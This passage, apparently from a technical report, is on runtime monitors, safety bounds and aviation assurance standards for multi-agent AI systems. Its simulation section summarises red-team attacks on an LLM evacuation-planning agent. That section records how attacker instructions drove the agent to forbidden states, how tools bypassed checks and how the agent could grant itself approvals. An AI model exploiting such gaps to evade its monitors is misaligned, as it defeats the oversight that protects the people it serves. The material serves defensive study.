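The monitor lowers the bound by a factor of about 92 but leaves it just above the customer's limit of 10⁻⁴. The bound would still exceed the limit if detection and correction were ten times as reliable, but halving the harms the monitor does not cover would bring it within the limit.

u is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. By the 3/r rule, showing that u is below 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 hours (3.4 years for one copy of the system) of realistic operation without an uncovered harm. Someone also has to look for these harms, because the monitor will not report them.

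### Estimating how often the monitor fails

The same rule applies to q, with violations in place of hours. To be 95% confident that q is below 1 in 1,000, the developers have to observe the system detect and correct about 3,000 violations without a failure.

Waiting for these violations to happen by themselves saves no time. At one violation per 100 hours, 3,000 violations take 300,000 hours, or 34 years. A direct trial to show that uncaught violations occur less than once in 100,000 hours would take just as long. The two times are always equal, because 3/q violations at a rate of v per hour take 3/(vq) hours.

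Testing before deployment is faster because developers can cause violations on purpose. In a simulator, they can make agent B issue a forbidden command 3,000 times in an afternoon. However, the results apply only to violations like the staged ones, and they will be too optimistic if the tests leave out causes that disable the agent and the monitor together. If a monitor has been proved correct, its remaining failures come from false assumptions in the proof, such as the assumption that the trace is complete.

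### Checking part of a property first

*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) divides the checking of a single property between a model checker and a monitor. The idea goes back to "Model check what you can, runtime verify the rest" (Hinrichs et al., 2014). Ferrando and Malvone apply it to the undecidable problem of whether a team of agents that remember everything but observe only part of the state has a strategy for reaching its goal.

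For example, two robots may need to be able to reach a loading bay where robot 1 can then keep the exit clear for ever:

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ F (bay ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G clear)

The method has three steps:

1. Software extracts the parts of the model in which every agent can tell all the states apart. Questions about strategies are decidable there.
2. A model checker settles what it can in these parts. If it proves that robot 1 can keep the exit clear from certain states, the software labels those states.
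3. The software removes the strategy operators from the rest of the property. This leaves an ordinary temporal formula, "the robots eventually reach the bay in a labelled state", which a monitor can check during a real run.

Cutting out part of a model could produce wrong answers, so the software replaces the missing states with a dead end in which none of the desired properties hold. A strategy that works under this pessimistic assumption also works in the full model. To prove that no strategy exists, the software uses an optimistic dead end instead.

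The runtime verdict is weaker than the original property. If the robots reach a labelled state, this shows that they can reach it when all the agents in the system cooperate, but not that robots 1 and 2 could reach it against opposition or that they will reach it next time. For properties that a finite run can violate, a violation proves only that success is not guaranteed. The group might have succeeded with different choices, so a violation does not support the stronger conclusion in the paper's soundness theorem, that all the agents together could not have succeeded.

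Ferrando and Malvone ran the method on 10,000 random models at each of several levels of missing information, and it gave a definite result more than 80% of the time. They had no realistic models to test it on. Many of the definite results presumably concern the weaker question about full cooperation, so the method is more useful for finding out what a group can do than for guaranteeing its behavior.

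### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A monitor can check a proof's assumptions while the system runs. Ferrando and Malvone mention a 2017 framework of this general kind for robots, by Ankush Desai, Tommaso Dreossi and Sanjit Seshia. It combines model checking with runtime verification and extracts the assumptions that come from simplifying the model.

Under the creation law with a grace period, B must not create a new C if another has been free for more than half a second. The developers prove that B obeys this law if every status message arrives within half a second. A monitor can compare when C sends each message with when it arrives. But it cannot tell that a message is late until the half second is over, and by then B may be about to create an agent based on old information.

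The developers can solve this by making each C report its state ten times a second, even when nothing has changed. B may create an agent only if every C's latest report is "busy" and less than half a second old. If a C has become free since its latest report, it has been free for less than half a second, so B obeys the law however slow the network is. This requires the clocks to agree, and a network fault now prevents B from creating any agents.

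An assumption monitor can also give an early warning. If the proof assumes there is only one B, the monitor can raise an alarm when the customer adds a second, before either B breaks a law. Other assumptions are harder to check. If the developers left a kind of fault out of their model, the trace may contain nothing that reveals it.

### Testing the monitor in simulation

*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes simulation at several levels of detail before deployment, followed by monitoring in flight. Developers can also run a monitor inside the simulation to test it together with the agent. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations.

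One of the agent's laws is that an aircraft with a protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo when it crosses the front line. The agent may request the marking, plan the route and change the cargo list, since each is lawful by itself. But if a note on the changed list mentions ammunition, crossing the line breaks the law. Detecting this requires information about the aircraft's location, earlier events and the meaning of the note, so the researchers used a separate monitor for each. The system tries every proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the monitors' combined verdict allows it.

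The researchers wrote nine attacks, each a sequence of actions that leads to a violation.

| What checks the actions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| One of the three monitors | 78% |
| Two of the three monitors | 33% to 56% |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 11% |
| All three, also blocking suspected violations | 0% |
| A rule that looks at each action separately | 67% |

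The three monitors together refused none of the nine harmless runs, while the rule for separate actions refused three. The researchers also compared their monitor with MonPoly on the laws about the order of events, and both reported violations at the same six of 32 time points.

The monitors missed none of the nine attacks, but this is weak evidence because the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate reaches 29.9%. The researchers therefore generated 400 variations in each of two settings, including both attacks and harmless runs. The monitors again missed no attacks, which lowered the upper limit to 1.8%. Even at a 1.8% miss rate, one violation per 100 hours would result in 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ uncaught violations per hour, which exceeds the customer's total limit.

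The generated runs also revealed a mistake in the monitor. Two rules looked up the same kind of approval under different names, so the monitor rejected all 33 requests to open a channel that had the proper approval. The hand-written attack that opened a channel didn't reveal the mistake because it included no approval, so both lookups failed.

In another experiment, a scripted planner tried to evacuate patients as quickly as possible without knowing the rules about sharing their records. It broke the rules in 77% of 400 runs without the monitors and in none with them. The share of runs in which it delivered the record fell from 100% to 85%. All 60 failed deliveries were among the 79 runs in which the planner could reach no permitted destination. In the other 19, the record presumably contained nothing that the rules protected. The monitors therefore prevented delivery only when the planner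 could not have delivered the record without breaking the rules.

Tests with a real language model provide much less evidence. Attackers' instructions led a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitors and in none of 12 with them. The monitors also blocked an average of 4.6 actions per run when there was no attack.

Two problems were unrelated to how the researchers wrote the laws. Some tools could produce a restricted effect without passing through the relevant check, and the agent could issue itself an approval that the laws required. Kekatos and colleagues fixed both and added a test that tries every tool that can store a record, but they cannot be sure they found every such gap. Because they designed the attacks around their own laws, the study provides a good deal of evidence about q for these kinds of attack but almost none about u.

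### Using runtime records to improve tests and laws

Once the system is in use, its records can replace some of the guesses in the safety argument. Developers can count the violations to estimate v and turn each one into a test that every later version must pass. If users complain about long waits while the monitor reports no violations, the developers have found part of u and can write a law about the length of B's queue.

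Developers can test a new law on old traces before they enforce it. If a limit of 60 messages would have raised the alarm every Monday morning without any complaint from users, it is probably too strict. A replay cannot show what the agents would have done after a correction, so the developers still need a simulation. Also, when the runtime blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm.

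New versions of a system need new evidence, a position the FAA also takes in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Developers may use data from aircraft in service to detect deficiencies and retrain an AI system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before release.

### What the aviation standard requires

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of argument, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It covers aircraft that contain a "complex function", meaning one that developers have not assured by accepted aviation methods. As in Simplex, a monitor can hand control to a trusted fallback, called a recovery function. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft. One expected benefit is that manufacturers can upgrade the complex function with fewer changes to the aircraft's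 approval.

The designer has to measure every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, and make sure the system detects and handles failures of the runtime components. The standard also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the draft standard, explains that the runtime components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without them.

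The designer must also calculate where the protection works:

coverage = (all conditions with a working monitor) ∩ (all conditions with a working recovery function)

If a drone's monitor works between 50 and 400 metres above the ground and its recovery function works between 100 and 500 metres, the coverage is 100 to 400 metres, and the drone may use the system only within that range. The formula does not account for whether the monitor suits the recovery function. A monitor for engine faults, for example, is little use with a recovery function for steering faults. Nagarajan and colleagues add, in words, that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery function.

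The standard leaves a large gap for multiagent systems. It addresses one runtime assurance system at a time and allows several if they do not compete to control the same output. Two drones meet this condition when each controls only its own motors, but their recovery manoeuvres can still make them collide.

Meeting F3269 also does not guarantee approval. When ASTM wrote it, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions. In its roadmap, the FAA calls existing software guidance inadequate for AI that learned its task from data. For now, the agency works out requirements with companies project by project and wants to gain experience in lower-risk uses first. It treats systems that continue to learn in flight as a research topic. It is also sponsoring work on new methods, such as a report by Paul, Prince and colleagues on assuring aerospace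 systems that use machine learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with no person present. In a paper prepared for a September conference, EASA (2026) asks for both evidence from validation and monitoring after deployment. The paper does not mention F3269.

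### Harm that a correction cannot prevent

Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider, can't be undone, so a monitor can help only if it checks them beforehand. Even that may not be enough for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences, so an agent could pass every check and still make an irreversible mistake.

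Designers can make some of these actions reversible. A mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a database can keep deleted records for a month. Designers can also limit the damage. If software allows an agent at most ten payments a day of up to $1,000 each, the agent cannot lose more than $10,000 a day, even if the monitor misses every bad payment.

Other violations are reversible at first, but the monitor detects them too late. Suppose an agent is copying customer records to the wrong place at 50 per second, and the harm becomes serious at 1,000 records. If detection takes four seconds and stopping the agent takes two, the agent copies another 300 records in those six seconds, so the monitor has to react by the 700th record. At 500 records per second, the agent would copy 3,000 in that time. No threshold could then prevent serious harm, so the designers would have to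 slow the agent down.

The hardest case is a system with no safe state to fall back to. If every correction fails, q is 1 and the bound becomes v + u. The monitor then contributes nothing, and the developers must again show that the agent itself hardly ever breaks a law. Sometimes they can make the agent keep a safe state to return to. For instance, an agent that moves customer records can leave the originals in place until it has checked the copies.

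Stopping an essential service may itself cause harm. If the three agents handled emergency calls, shutting them down would leave callers without help, so the fallback would have to keep answering calls. F3269 allows a person to act as the recovery function, so human dispatchers could take over. But enough of them would have to be on duty, and the developers would have to test how quickly they could take over.
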